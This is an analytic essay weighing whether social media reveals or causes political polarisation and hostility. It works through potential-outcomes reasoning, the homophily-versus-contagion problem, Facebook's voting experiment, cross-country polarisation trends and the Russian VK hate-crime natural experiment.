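One cause can affect two groups differently, which weakens the point about Republicans and Democrats. Livingston and Miller (2024), in *Considering the Assumptions of the Technocentric Model of Democratic Flourishing and Decay*, argue that conservative parties depend on outside organisations, which can make a party more extreme. Social media allowed hashtags and Facebook groups to act as such organisations, and the Republicans may be unable to distance themselves from movements such as QAnon and Stop the Steal. On this theory, the platforms did a good deal of harm, mostly on the right.

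The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, because the other three could all be true even if platforms produced many new views as well as revealing many existing ones.

### Is "normalising" a view a way of causing something?

Williams argues that revealing popular opinions also changes politics. In the Public Seminar essay, he writes that their "public revelation and normalization" explains social media's most dangerous effects, including the help it gives right-wing populists. In his account, voters, content creators and ambitious politicians all learned that populist ideas were more popular than they had thought. He quotes the journalist John Burn-Murdoch, who says this "shattered norms" that had kept radicals on the fringe.

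This is a causal claim, since it implies that without social media the norms would have lasted longer and populists would have done worse. In a hypothetical electorate of 1,000, 300 voters want much less immigration, but each thinks only about 50 people agree. They keep quiet, and no party represents their view. Then they learn from a platform how many they are, and a new party forms and wins 300 votes. Nobody has changed their mind about immigration, but the platform has changed the election result.

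Normalisation probably also changes what people believe. When people learn that a view is respectable, some who were undecided will probably adopt it, and some who held a mild version will hold a stronger one. *Polarization is the psychological foundation of collective engagement* makes a similar claim about right-wing populism. It argues that once people could share and discuss positions that law and custom had suppressed, those positions became "justified and normalized", which allowed groups to become more extreme. If that's right, Williams's own mechanism produces new opinions as well as revealing old ones. He could deny this only by saying that people hardly ever take their views from what they think others believe, which seems very unlikely.

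So Williams thinks social media reveals people's opinions but changes political results. He still disagrees with Haidt and Lewandowsky about whether it has led many people to hold views they wouldn't otherwise have held. Williams compares a world with gatekeepers to one without them, while Haidt compares the platforms before and after 2009–2012. Both comparisons could show a large effect.

The disagreement matters because the two sides would fix different things. If the main cause is that anyone can now speak to everyone, ranking posts to make feeds less inflammatory will help only a little. In *Let's Not Bring Back The Gatekeepers*, Williams recommends that established institutions argue in public with illiberal ideas instead of refusing to engage with them. If Haidt is right that social media has made it too easy for people to attack one another, it would make more sense to limit the features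 they use to do it.

### What the causal account has to explain

Nathan Witkin wrote a direct reply to Williams, which *Rebuttal* summarises. Witkin thinks the case against social media "has, if anything, been understated". His reply includes a theory that social media radicalised elites. If it mainly affected politicians, journalists and activists, an experiment on ordinary Facebook users would miss the effect almost entirely. Williams's own view lends this theory some support, because he thinks conspiracy theories now matter more among political leaders even if they are no more common among the public. But a defender of the theory would have to show that the platforms changed these people, rather than helping people who were already radical to win elections.

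American polarisation also predates social media, and any version of the causal account has to allow for that. Williams traces it to the parties' realignment over civil rights, decades before Facebook. Haidt doesn't blame the platforms for this earlier polarisation. After Meta's head of research cited a study of long-run trends in twelve countries against him, Haidt replied that his argument was about a sudden change in the early 2010s, not the past 50 years. The study had fitted one straight line to each country's figures, which could hide such a change. Haidt asked Matthew Gentzkow, who co-wrote the study, whether the lines could be allowed to bend in the early 2010s, and Gentzkow said there was too little data after 2010 for a reliable answer. The study is therefore not evidence for or against Haidt's claim.

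Even if the trend clearly changed around 2010, the financial crisis of 2008 could also explain the change. Witkin accepts that the crisis contributed but isn't convinced that it mattered as much as social media.

The figures for older Americans are a harder problem for the causal account. Its advocates can say that social media reached older people indirectly, through television hosts and politicians who use Twitter heavily. This is quite plausible, but if social media can affect non-users as much as users, the account no longer predicts a difference between the two groups, and its advocates shouldn't cite favourable differences as evidence.

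Countries where polarisation fell don't refute the claim that social media increases it, because other causes can outweigh the effect. Suppose that over ten years social media widens the gap between people's feelings for the two sides by 2 degrees on the feeling thermometer, while a quieter period in politics narrows it by 6. The gap shrinks by 4 degrees, but it would have shrunk by 6 without social media. With enough opposing causes, however, this account could fit any trend. To avoid this, its advocates have to predict where the effects will be larger, for example in two-party systems, and then test the prediction.

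Livingston and Miller describe a 2010 experiment by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, in which conservatives who read a correction about the Iraq War came to believe the false claim more firmly. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later found that this "backfire effect" disappeared when the correction was worded more simply, and they did not find it on dozens of other issues. People can therefore be easier to correct than the gloomier theories imply. This weakens the idea that a feed traps people in false beliefs, but not Haidt's claim that it intimidates them, which doesn't depend on what they believe.

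### Farrell's malformed publics

In *We're getting the social media crisis wrong*, published in January 2025, Farrell argues that democracy depends less on wise individuals than on how people think together. Nobody can directly see what millions of citizens want, so societies rely on devices such as elections and opinion polls for an approximate picture. These devices also affect what they measure. For example, the voting system in the United States and Britain tends to turn politics into a contest between two parties. When Republicans told pollsters that Barack Obama was secretly a Muslim, Farrell thinks many were saying what their side was supposed to say, and didn't believe it the way they believed that water is wet.

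Farrell thinks social media is another such device, and a bad one. His main example is internet pornography. Many people watch it, but only a tiny fraction pay, and the companies make what the paying customers like. As a result, certain taboos appear far more often than most viewers would choose. Viewers, including teenagers, get a mistaken idea of what other people expect from sex, and some of them act on it.

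Farrell believes something similar happens in politics, where a feed overrepresents some parts of the public and people adjust to what they take to be the general opinion. They may repeat slogans they don't believe, hide opinions they do hold, or misjudge who their allies are. He says this "isn't brainwashing", and that radical changes in what people believe are probably much rarer than most of us think. He doesn't put all the blame on algorithms either, and explains in *Platforms, Polarization and Democracy* (Farrell, 2024) that he and the statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote an article against that view.

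Farrell's and Williams's views are closer to each other than to the popular idea that people believe whatever Facebook shows them, because both think the important change is in what people believe about each other. But Williams thinks people used to underestimate how popular populist ideas were and now know better, while Farrell thinks social media gives them a distorted picture. Van Bavel's comparison of a feed to a funhouse mirror fits Farrell's view. Williams and Farrell could each be right about different opinions. Someone might learn from X that many people want less immigration, but also come to believe wrongly that most of those people hate immigrants.

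One advantage of Farrell's theory is that it could still be true even if experiments find that nobody's opinions change. But this also makes it harder to disprove, and Farrell asks readers to treat it with scepticism. Newspapers and polls also give a distorted picture of the public, so he needs to show that social media gives people a worse picture than they would otherwise have, and that they behave differently because of it.

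Much of Farrell's worry is about the platforms' owners. *Reining in Our Tech God-Emperors* describes how Elon Musk helped defeat a spending bill in December 2024 and announced on X that the voice of the people had triumphed. Farrell thinks it was Musk's own voice, amplified by a platform he owns. Lewandowsky has also become more concerned about owners. In the University of Potsdam's *It is a race against the dark forces* (2025), he says the biggest threat to democracy is billionaires who have decided it isn't in their interest. But whether a platform's owner distorts debate is a separate question from whether social media would distort it under any owner.

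### Who benefits from each answer

Meta has the most obvious interest in this dispute, because governments have a reason to regulate its products if Haidt is right and much less of one if Williams is right. Meta's head of research gave the company's answer to Haidt in *What the Research on Social Media's Impact on Democracy and Daily Life* (Raychoudhury, 2022), which cited studies showing that polarisation began before Facebook and had fallen in some countries where Facebook use grew. Those findings are real, but Gentzkow told Haidt that the article had left out a randomised experiment of his own, in which people who gave up Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections became less polarised. In *Yes, Social Media Really is Undermining Democracy*, Haidt compares Meta's appeal to unsettled science with that of the tobacco companies.

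Meta has conflicting interests, though. It makes its money from advertising, so it needs advertisers to believe that what people see on Facebook can influence them.

Other people benefit from the causal account. Newspapers and broadcasters compete with social media for attention and advertising. Livingston and Miller note that fears about technology and democracy have brought millions of dollars to university research centres. Williams thinks the account also comforts liberals, who would rather blame an algorithm than their fellow citizens, while people who like populism tend to prefer the story that social media gave the public a voice. Gurri, for instance, now supports Trump. Williams dislikes what he thinks social media revealed, but he publishes his essays in an online newsletter and says social media has improved his reading.

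None of this shows that anybody is wrong. An interest is a reason to check what someone has left out, as Haidt did with Meta, but the argument still has to be judged on the evidence. People in the two camps can also work together. Altay, whom Williams cites against alarm about misinformation, co-wrote *Fractured Reality* (Scharfbillig, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2026), a European Commission report that Lewandowsky co-led.

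### What evidence would separate the positions

The three positions lead to different expectations, although their authors haven't stated all of them in this form.

| What researchers could observe | If Williams is right | If Haidt and Lewandowsky are right | If Farrell is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private opinions and feelings over time | Much the same as without social media, but people express them more openly | More hostile or extreme than without social media | Perhaps much the same |
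| Timing of trends | No consistent change when platforms arrive or add new features | A bend after people adopt the platforms, or after the changes of 2009–2012 | A bend in what people think others believe |
| Experiments that remove or alter the feed | Little change in attitudes | Less hostility or fewer false beliefs | Little change in attitudes, but different guesses about other people's |
| Users' guesses about public opinion | More accurate than without social media | Too extreme, because aggressive minorities dominate | Wrong in whatever direction the platform selects |
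| An open platform with no ranking and no easy sharing | Populists still gain | Much less harm | A distorted picture remains, though perhaps a different one |

The strongest evidence against Williams would be a finding that many people had adopted views because of their feeds, or that the views that dominate social media are unpopular in the country at large. The strongest evidence against Haidt and Lewandowsky would be trends that did not change even after researchers accounted for other causes, combined with experiments in which whole communities changed their use of social media and nothing else changed as a result. Farrell's position would be seriously weakened if users judged public opinion as well as they would have without social media, or if correcting their mistakes did not change what they said and did.

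Some results would be less informative than they look because they fit all three positions. Williams expects people who leave Facebook to keep the same opinions, but Farrell can accept that result too. So can Haidt, if the harm comes from fear within institutions such as universities, because one person leaving Facebook doesn't reduce that fear. A survey showing that people express more hostility now than in 2005 would also fit all three positions, unless it could establish what the same people privately thought in 2005 but kept to themselves out of politeness.

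## How revealing and causing can be told apart

Dan Williams, Haidt and Farrell disagree about what people would have thought and done without social media. A notation that the statistician Donald Rubin developed in the 1970s makes it clear exactly what researchers would need to know. Take any person, i, and measure how hostile they are to the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. Y_i(1) is the score this person has if they use a platform, and Y_i(0) is the score the same person would have at the same moment if they didn't. These are the person's potential outcomes, and the effect of the platform on person i is

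Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)

Someone who would score 60 with the platform and 45 without it is 15 points more hostile because of it. Someone who would score 60 either way may post a lot of abuse, but the platform has only given them somewhere to post it. If the revelation account is right, the two scores are about the same for most people. If the causal account is right, the score with the platform, Y_i(1), is clearly higher for many people. Y could also stand for a vote, or for a guess about what other people think, so Farrell could be right about one outcome and Williams about another.

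Each person either uses the platform or doesn't, so researchers can observe only one of each person's two scores, however many people they survey. At best, they can estimate an average effect by using some people as stand-ins for what others would have been like. Most of the difficulties concern whether those people are good stand-ins.

### Hostile users or a platform that makes them hostile

Suppose a survey finds that average hostility is 60 among a platform's users and 40 among non-users. At least three different situations would produce this result.

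| | Users, as they are | Users, had they not used it | Non-users, as they are | Effect on users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile people join | 60 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| The platform makes people hostile | 60 | 40 | 40 | +20 |
| Very hostile people join and calm down | 60 | 70 | 40 | −10 |

The first and third columns come from the survey and are the same in every row. The 20-point gap is always the sum of the platform's effect on its users and the difference that would have existed between the two groups anyway (0 + 20, 20 + 0 or −10 + 30). The survey can't show how much of the gap comes from each.

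Williams relies on this point when he says correlations between political attitudes and media use often arise because people look for material that fits what they already think (selective exposure). Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, raise the same doubt about surveys that link one-sided news to polarised attitudes. But this doesn't favour the revelation account, because the second row fits the survey as well as the first does. Interviewing people before and after they join a platform is an improvement, but some may join because they are already becoming angrier.

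### Why friends are alike

The spread of opinions among friends is hard to interpret because people choose friends who resemble them, a tendency sociologists call homophily. If a user's friends become hostile in January and the user becomes hostile in February, the friends may have influenced the user, or the similarity that drew them together may explain both changes.

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) begins with the question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Joey's friend Ian might jump because Joey's example inspires him. Or they may have become friends through a shared love of roller coasters, and the same taste for thrills makes both of them jump. They may also both be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it is collapsing and jumping is safer than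 staying. Stopping Joey would help keep Ian from jumping only if Joey influences him.

Shalizi and Thomas prove that if an unrecorded trait affects both whom people befriend and how they behave, observation alone can't separate influence from homophily without further strong assumptions. Suppose the trait is a short temper, and Joey and Ian are friends. Joey's angry posts in January are evidence that he is short-tempered. Since short-tempered people tend to befriend each other, the posts are also evidence that Ian is short-tempered, which makes it more likely that he will post angrily in February. Joey's posts therefore predict Ian's even if Ian never reads them. Taking Ian's own earlier posts into account doesn't solve the problem, because they are only a rough guide to his temper. A researcher would have to measure the trait itself, or at least the part of it that affects friendship or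 behaviour. According to *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017), the available data on social networks are highly unlikely to include enough such traits.

Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler thought they could separate influence from shared environment in their well-known study of whether obesity spreads between friends. They used cases where one person named a friend who didn't name them back. If a shared environment explained the likeness between the two, it should look the same in both directions, but if influence explained it, the named friend should affect the namer more than the reverse. Shalizi and Thomas tested this argument on an artificial network of 400 people who had no influence on each other. Hidden traits drove people's behaviour, and people preferred to name friends who were close to average. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the results still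 showed the asymmetry that was supposed to indicate influence.

Their other simulation is a problem for the revelation account. Each person has a fixed trait, such as social class, and mostly knows people who share it. Everyone starts with one of two opinions, chosen by coin toss, and from then on almost always copies a randomly chosen acquaintance. After some time, each opinion becomes common in a different class, so a survey would suggest that class determines opinion. In one run the association later reversed, although nobody had changed class.

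Williams attributes much of the distrust of experts on the American right to the "diploma divide", the movement of voters without degrees towards the Republicans. He may well be right, but the correlation between education and distrust doesn't by itself show that the distrust would have existed anyway. People without degrees might have picked it up from each other, online or elsewhere, though the simulation is far too simple to show that they did.

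### The Facebook voting experiment

Random assignment deals with both problems. If researchers decide at random who uses a platform, the two groups will on average be equally hostile beforehand, so any later difference comes from the platform or from chance. To test influence between friends, researchers can change the behavior of randomly chosen people and see whether their friends follow. Facebook did something like this on the day of the 2010 American congressional elections.

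Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, report that about 60 million adults saw a message at the top of their feeds. It encouraged them to vote, gave them an "I Voted" button and showed the faces of up to six friends who had already pressed it. Another 611,044 people saw the message without the faces, and 613,096 saw no message. The researchers looked up 6.3 million users in public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the faces than among those who saw no message. The message without faces had no measurable effect.

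Bond and colleagues also compared the friends of people who had seen the faces with the friends of people who had seen no message. Because Facebook had chosen the groups at random, homophily couldn't explain any difference between their friends. Each close friend who saw the message with faces made a user 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote. Less close friends made no detectable difference. The researchers estimate that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and 280,000 more through close friends.

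The second figure is much less certain than it looks. The researchers estimated the combined effect of a user's close friends at 1.8 points, but when they reshuffled the groups at random, which removed any real effect, they still got results of up to about 1.2 points in either direction. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and estimated 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 through close friends. The indirect effect was about twice the direct one, compared with nearly five times in the first experiment, though the ratios aren't strictly comparable because the second study used a narrower definition of a close friend. Both experiments still suggest that most of the effect came through other people.

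This is also a case where revealing one thing caused another. The faces accurately showed users that their friends had voted, and some users who would otherwise have stayed at home then voted.

### One person's use and everyone's use

If Ian's vote depends on what his friends saw, then Y_i(1) isn't a single number. It has to specify what everyone else is doing as well. Y_i(1, all) can stand for person i's score when they and everyone else use the platform, Y_i(0, all) for their score when they alone don't, and Y_i(0, none) for their score when nobody does. There are then two effects to distinguish:

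Individual effect = average of Y_i(1, all) − Y_i(0, all)

Society-wide effect = average of Y_i(1, all) − Y_i(0, none)

*Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) gives these definitions for quitting. Restating them for use, as here, reverses the signs. Subtracting the individual effect from the society-wide effect leaves the average of Y_i(0, all) − Y_i(0, none). This is the spillover, the platform's effect on someone who doesn't use it. Suppose people's average hostility is 60 when everyone uses a platform, would be 57 for someone who left alone, and would be 45 if the platform didn't exist. The individual effect is 3 points, the society-wide effect is 15, and the spillover is 12. An experiment that paid a few hundred people to leave would measure the individual effect of 3 points.

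In the voting experiment, where "using" means seeing the message, the individual effect was 0.39 points, because nearly everyone else saw it too. The spillover was 1.8 points, so the society-wide effect would be about 2.2. But about 98% of users saw the message with faces, so hardly anyone had several close friends who had missed it. The spillover was therefore calculated by multiplying the estimated effect of one friend, which assumes that a fifth friend's example matters as much as the first's.

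Felton compares a withdrawal experiment to asking one person to give up smoking in a cramped apartment building full of heavy smokers. The paper is about the mental health of American teenagers, which has declined since about 2012, and it describes several ways a platform could affect a girl who has left it. Her friends may show her posts on their phones, or pass on anxieties they picked up online. Newspapers may print more bad news because people share it more. And if her friends arrange everything on the platform, she may be lonelier for having left, although she wouldn't be if they had all left with her. In that case, leaving alone could make her worse off even if teenagers would be better off if everyone left. Some of these indirect effects may also be helpful, for instance if widespread use pressures companies to remove harmful posts.

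Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that experiments that switch people to a chronological feed have the same difficulty. Like the 1% of users whom Twitter kept on such a feed, the participants still see what friends with algorithmic feeds share, so the experiments compare a lot of algorithmic selection with somewhat less of it.

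One solution is to assign whole groups of people who know each other, such as schools or networks of friends, to the same condition. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that platforms have long tested their own products this way. It's difficult for researchers outside the companies, because groups have contact with other groups and many members won't cooperate. Felton mentions one such trial in which only about 33% of the people around the main participants deactivated their accounts. The trial still gave some indication that larger interventions have larger effects per person. Even a perfect trial of this kind would miss changes in newspapers or political parties, because detecting those would require a substantial part of a country to log off.

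### Starting and stopping

Most withdrawal experiments recruit people who have used a platform for years and ask them to stop for a few weeks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine testing the language app Duolingo in the same way. In their example, researchers choose long-time users at random, stop them from using the app for a week, and find that these users speak Spanish about as well as before. This result would not show that the app had taught them nothing.

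This is called hysteresis, which means that removing a cause doesn't necessarily undo its effect. A person who learned from Twitter to despise Republicans may still despise them in November, after a break from the site. When they return, they will also still follow the same people, some of whom an algorithm perhaps recommended. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see hysteresis in an experiment on X, in which turning the algorithmic feed on affected users' politics but turning it off did not.

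Felton makes the comparison precise by writing out each person's history. To find out what social media has done to 16-year-olds, we would compare those who joined at 14 with those who never joined. The usual trial takes people who have used it for two years and compares those who continue for another three weeks with those who stop for three weeks. The two comparisons could give the same answer only if the first two years of use didn't change the effect of the last three weeks. A girl who has learned to compare herself with everyone she sees may keep doing so after she logs off, while a boy who joins for the first time may pick up the habit within weeks.

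Short experiments can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of asking long-term smokers to stop for two weeks. The smokers become irritable and gain weight, so a researcher who ended the study there might recommend smoking to improve mood and control weight. Smokers' cravings are part of a feedback loop in which each cigarette relieves discomfort that earlier ones helped to cause. Recommendations may work in a similar way, since a program learns what users like partly from choices that its earlier suggestions influenced. Measuring those choices once can't show how much of a user's taste existed before the suggestions began.

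### What a small effect leaves open

It is therefore risky to conclude from a small experimental effect that social media has done little to society. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), who ran the largest withdrawal experiment, warn in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* that they could estimate only the effect of individuals deactivating their accounts for five weeks, and that removing many users might also change what the media cover.

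But a weakness in the evidence against a large effect isn't evidence for one, and Felton says the paper defends the case against social media from one line of criticism without endorsing it. The economist Cunningham (2023) tried to estimate how large the total effect might be. Three experiments with Facebook's feed around the 2020 election found effects on affective polarisation below 0.03 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people ordinarily differ from one another. National polarisation had risen by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. Since each experiment changed only part of each participant's own feed for about six weeks before the survey, Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times larger than what such experiments would measure.

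Twenty times 0.03 is 0.6, or more than half of the national rise. But the margin of error was also about 0.03 in each direction, and multiplying it by 20 means social media could have reduced polarisation by a similar amount. The calculation therefore can't show whether social media increased polarisation, reduced it or had no effect. Cunningham concluded that social media probably isn't responsible for most of the rise, based on other evidence such as the growth of polarisation long before social media and the large audiences for cable television and talk radio.

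Bak-Coleman and colleagues are more confident about the direction of the error. They expect experiments to underestimate effects in general, because past use, spillovers and slow feedback all tend to make the two groups in an experiment more alike. This is plausible for many outcomes, but it need not always hold, and they accept that overestimates are possible. Some feedback weakens or reverses an effect, for example if people who see too much abuse start to avoid politics. Felton adds that the benefits of quitting might fade as people get used to life without the platform, so that they would be larger after three weeks than after three years.

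These arguments against experiments that found nothing also apply to experiments that found harm. When Haidt cites the four-week experiment in which people who left Facebook became less polarised, he is also relying on a few individuals who stopped for a short time. He could reply that the true effect must be even larger, but that follows only if such experiments consistently underestimate the effect. The experiments are better evidence on smaller questions, such as whether one person should take a month off Facebook, because they measured what happens when someone leaves while everyone else stays.

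### How much is due to the platform?

Even complete knowledge of every potential outcome might not settle how much of today's hostility is due to social media. Felton distinguishes the effects of a cause, which experiments measure, from the causes of an effect. His example is a patient who has heart surgery and survives. Suppose 90 of 100 patients survive with the operation and 80 of 100 without it. If the operation never kills anyone, 10 of the 90 survivors owe their lives to it. If it kills some patients who would have lived without it, it must save more than 10 others to reach the same total, and the trial can't show how many. The equivalent assumption for social media is that it never makes anyone less hostile. The experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina gives some reason to doubt that.

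Revealing and causing are also hard to tell apart when two causes work together. Suppose people in a town already hate a minority, and we count the attacks on its members each year.

| Attacks per year | Without the platform | With the platform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without prior hostility | 2 | 2 |
| With prior hostility | 4 | 10 |

The town has both the hostility and the platform, so there are 10 attacks. Removing the platform would prevent 6 of them (60%), and removing the hostility would prevent 8 (80%). The shares add up to 140% because 6 of the attacks need both causes, so removing either one prevents them. The platform does no harm where people don't already hate each other but more than doubles the number of attacks where they do, so its defenders and critics can both make true claims about it.

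Epidemiologists have dealt for decades with causes whose shares add up to more than the whole. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, give an example in which 1 person in 1,000 gets lung cancer without any special exposure, 5 with asbestos alone, 10 with smoking alone and 35 with both. Among people exposed to both, there would be 30 fewer cases without smoking and 25 fewer without asbestos, which adds up to 55 although there are only 35 cases. Splitting the joint cases equally, for example, would make the shares add up, but that split would be a convention and wouldn't predict how many cases would be prevented if people stopped smoking.

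*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) explains that a cause is also stronger when the other conditions it needs are more common. If 10 towns out of 100 have the prior hostility, the platform adds 60 attacks a year in total. If 50 do, it adds 300, although neither the software nor anyone's response to it has changed. One country's figure may therefore be a poor guide to another's.

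The table assumes that the hostility existed before the platform arrived. Suppose instead that the platform arrives in a peaceful town, creates the hostility and then makes it worse. Attacks rise from 2 to 10, so the platform has caused 8. If the town later bans it but people go on hating each other, attacks fall only to 4, so the ban prevents 6. A historian asking how much harm the platform did would need the first number, while a legislator deciding whether to ban it would need the second.

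## Trends before and after social media arrived

Political polarisation in the United States has grown fastest among the age groups least likely to use social media, the opposite of what one would expect if social media were the main cause. *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2017) combines eight existing measures of polarisation into an index and compares age groups, since young Americans took up social media much faster than old ones. *Social Media and Political Polarization* (Gentzkow, 2018) gives figures for a very similar index of nine measures, which equals 1 in 1996. By 2012 it had risen by 0.38 among people aged 75 and over, fewer than 20% of whom used social media, and by 0.05 among people under 40, about 80% of whom did. The index for all adults also grew almost as quickly in the decades before the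 internet as it did afterwards.

Shapiro said in a Brown University announcement (2017) that the pattern still held in 2016. *A note on internet use and the 2016 U.S. presidential election outcome* found that Donald Trump, if anything, did better than the earlier Republican trend among the groups least active online.

Gentzkow accepts that social media could have polarised the young while something else polarised the old, or that it could have affected the old indirectly. As an invented example, if using social media adds 0.10 to a person's polarisation index, and 80% of the young and 20% of the old use it, the direct effect is 0.08 on the young and 0.02 on the old. Everything else, including spillovers, must then add 0.36 among the old and subtract 0.03 among the young. A spillover that affected everyone equally couldn't do that. Either it would have to affect mainly older people, as it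 might if it came through cable news, or something else would have to be reducing polarisation among the young. A research brief for the Cato Institute, based on the same work, concludes that indirect effects would have to be quite large relative to the direct one for the internet to be the main cause. That seems right, but social media could still be a smaller cause.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the two surveys of "the old" covered different generations, since someone who was 75 in 2012 was 59 in 1996. Part of the rise may have come from one generation replacing another, rather than from anyone becoming more polarised.

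### Twelve countries

Social media spread through all rich countries, so if it were a powerful cause, polarisation should have risen in most of them. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro tested this in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, using 149 surveys from twelve countries. In the United States, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one grew from 27.4 degrees in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. These gaps are wider than the University of Arizona's, probably because Boxell and colleagues left out people who named a party only when pressed. Over the whole period, the gap grew in six countries and shrank in six, the finding Williams and Meta rely on.

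The published paper also lets each country's trend line bend in 2000, and this gives a rather different picture.

| Change in the gap, in degrees per decade | Whole period | Before 2000 | After 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | +5.6 | +2.8 | +9.3 |
| Switzerland | +5.1 | +6.8 | +0.4 |
| France | +2.6 | +1.5 | +5.1 |
| Denmark | +2.1 | +1.7 | +3.4 |
| Canada | +1.5 | −0.1 | +4.7 |
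| New Zealand | +1.4 | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Japan | −0.3 | −2.3 | +6.6 |
| Australia | −0.5 | −4.7 | +0.5 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −2.0 | −0.1 |
| Norway | −1.5 | −3.0 | +0.4 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | −5.3 | +3.4 |
| Germany | −3.7 | −4.6 | −2.4 |

After 2000, polarisation rose in ten of the twelve countries, and in every country except Switzerland it either rose faster than before or fell more slowly. This fits the causal account better than the statement that polarisation fell in half of them. But the evidence is weak. Outside Germany, each figure for the later period depends on three to seven surveys, and the change in trend is statistically significant only in the United States and Sweden. The year 2000 is also four years before Facebook opened and a decade before the changes that Haidt blames.

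In an earlier version with nine countries, Boxell and colleagues concluded that the trends were more consistent with causes distinctive to the United States, such as partisan cable news and racial divisions, than with the internet. They were more cautious in the later version, which covered twelve countries. Countries where online news grew faster did not polarise faster, and the trends were most closely linked to polarisation among politicians. The realignment over civil rights had begun to divide American politicians long before social media, so this link doesn't clearly support Witkin's theory that social media radicalised elites. Twelve countries are also too few to separate causes that often grew together.

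### Which came first

Comparisons between age groups or countries can't show whether the people who became more hostile were the ones using social media. A panel survey can, because it interviews the same people repeatedly. It can also show whether heavy use came before hostility, as we would expect if social media makes people hostile, or after it, as we would if hostile people seek out social media.

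Nordbrandt (2023), in *Affective polarization in the digital age*, used a Dutch panel to test whether social media use affects people's feelings about other parties or the reverse. People's feelings affected their later use, but their use had no detectable effect on their later feelings. The results differed between platforms and between heavier and lighter users. This is good evidence of selection, but it may not hold elsewhere because the Netherlands is one of the countries where people dislike opposing parties least.

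A panel can also miss effects that fade between interviews. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* compares the same people at different times and finds that their affective polarisation was 0.03 standard deviations higher when they used Twitter. The difference is very small, and Twitter may not have caused it, since an infuriating news story could both make someone angrier and prompt them to use Twitter.

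Most of the studies of polarisation in the systematic review by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues link it to digital media, and the 24 articles with causal evidence mostly agree with the rest. This may not contradict Nordbrandt, because the review counts the direction of each result but not its size, so a difference as small as 0.03 standard deviations counts as much as a large one. The review also includes surprisingly few studies that found no effect, perhaps because researchers tend not to publish them. Registering plans in advance makes it harder to leave out unwelcome findings, but researchers had done so for only 13 of the 354 results the review counted.

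Its results also vary by country. Harmful associations came mainly from Europe and the United States, while most of the beneficial ones, such as greater political participation, came from emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia. This matters because so much of the research on the subject is about the United States. In *Towards global equity in political polarization research*, Falkenberg, Cinelli and colleagues (2025) counted 1,309 papers on political polarisation that mention a particular country, 650 of which mention the United States.

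### How VK spread across Russia

In a natural experiment, researchers look for an accident that gave some people more of a technology than others, and use it in place of random assignment. One of the best such accidents happened in Russia. Pavel Durov launched VKontakte, or VK, a network much like Facebook, in October 2006 while studying at Saint Petersburg State University. At first people could join only by invitation through a student forum, so most early users were Durov's fellow students. They came from all over the country, and their friends and relatives at home joined next. Cities that happened to send more students to the university in those years therefore got VK sooner, and still had more users in 2011.

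In *Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019), Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues used this accident to estimate VK's effect on hate crime in 625 cities. They first found that a city with 10% more students in Durov's five-year cohort had about 1.4% more VK users in 2011. The number of students from the cohorts just before and after made no clear difference, which suggests that the result wasn't simply due to some cities having closer ties to Saint Petersburg.

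The next step is to see whether the same cities also had more hate crime, and to divide that difference by the difference in VK users. If they had, say, 2.8% more hate crimes (an invented figure), each additional 1% of users would account for 2% more. This works only if the number of students in Durov's cohort had no other connection with hate crime, once the researchers had allowed for factors such as a city's size, wages and education. Nobody can prove that, but the researchers could look for evidence against it. The cities that got more VK users because of the students had not voted more for nationalists in 2003, and they did not have more hate crime in 2004–2006, although the records for those years are incomplete.

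Across all cities, VK had no consistent effect on hate crime between 2007 and 2015, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large one. The effect depended on how nationalist a city had been before VK existed. Bursztyn and colleagues measured this by the 2003 vote for Rodina, an openly xenophobic party that won 9.2% nationally. In the cities where Rodina had done best, 10% more VK users led to 21.7% more hate crimes. VK did not increase hate crimes where Rodina had done worst, and the estimate for ethnic hate crimes alone was a decrease.

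This is the clearest case of a platform having an effect that depended on earlier conditions. VK caused attacks that would not otherwise have happened, but it did so in cities where many people had already voted for xenophobes. The results resemble the invented table of attacks in a town with and without prior hostility. If VK had only revealed existing hostility, there would have been no additional attacks, but the cities' earlier politics are needed to explain where those attacks happened.

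The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The 95% interval around the 21.7% estimate runs from about 5% to 47%. Dividing by a difference as small as 1.4% magnifies any error, and the students were a weaker predictor of VK use than statisticians would like. VK might also have made hate crimes more visible, so the Russian organisation that compiled the records heard of more of them. If so, the effect should be largest in small towns with few newspapers, but it appears to be larger in bigger cities.

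None of this would have shown up in the national trend. Recorded victims in these cities fell from 291 in 2007 to 41 in 2015, while VK grew from a student site into the country's largest network. The falling trends in some of the twelve countries could hide an effect in the same way.

### Accomplices or converts

VK could have increased hate crime by helping people who were already xenophobic find each other, or by making more people xenophobic. The effect was larger for crimes with several attackers, which suggests that finding accomplices mattered. But the effect also appeared in ethnic hate crimes by lone attackers, who didn't need accomplices.

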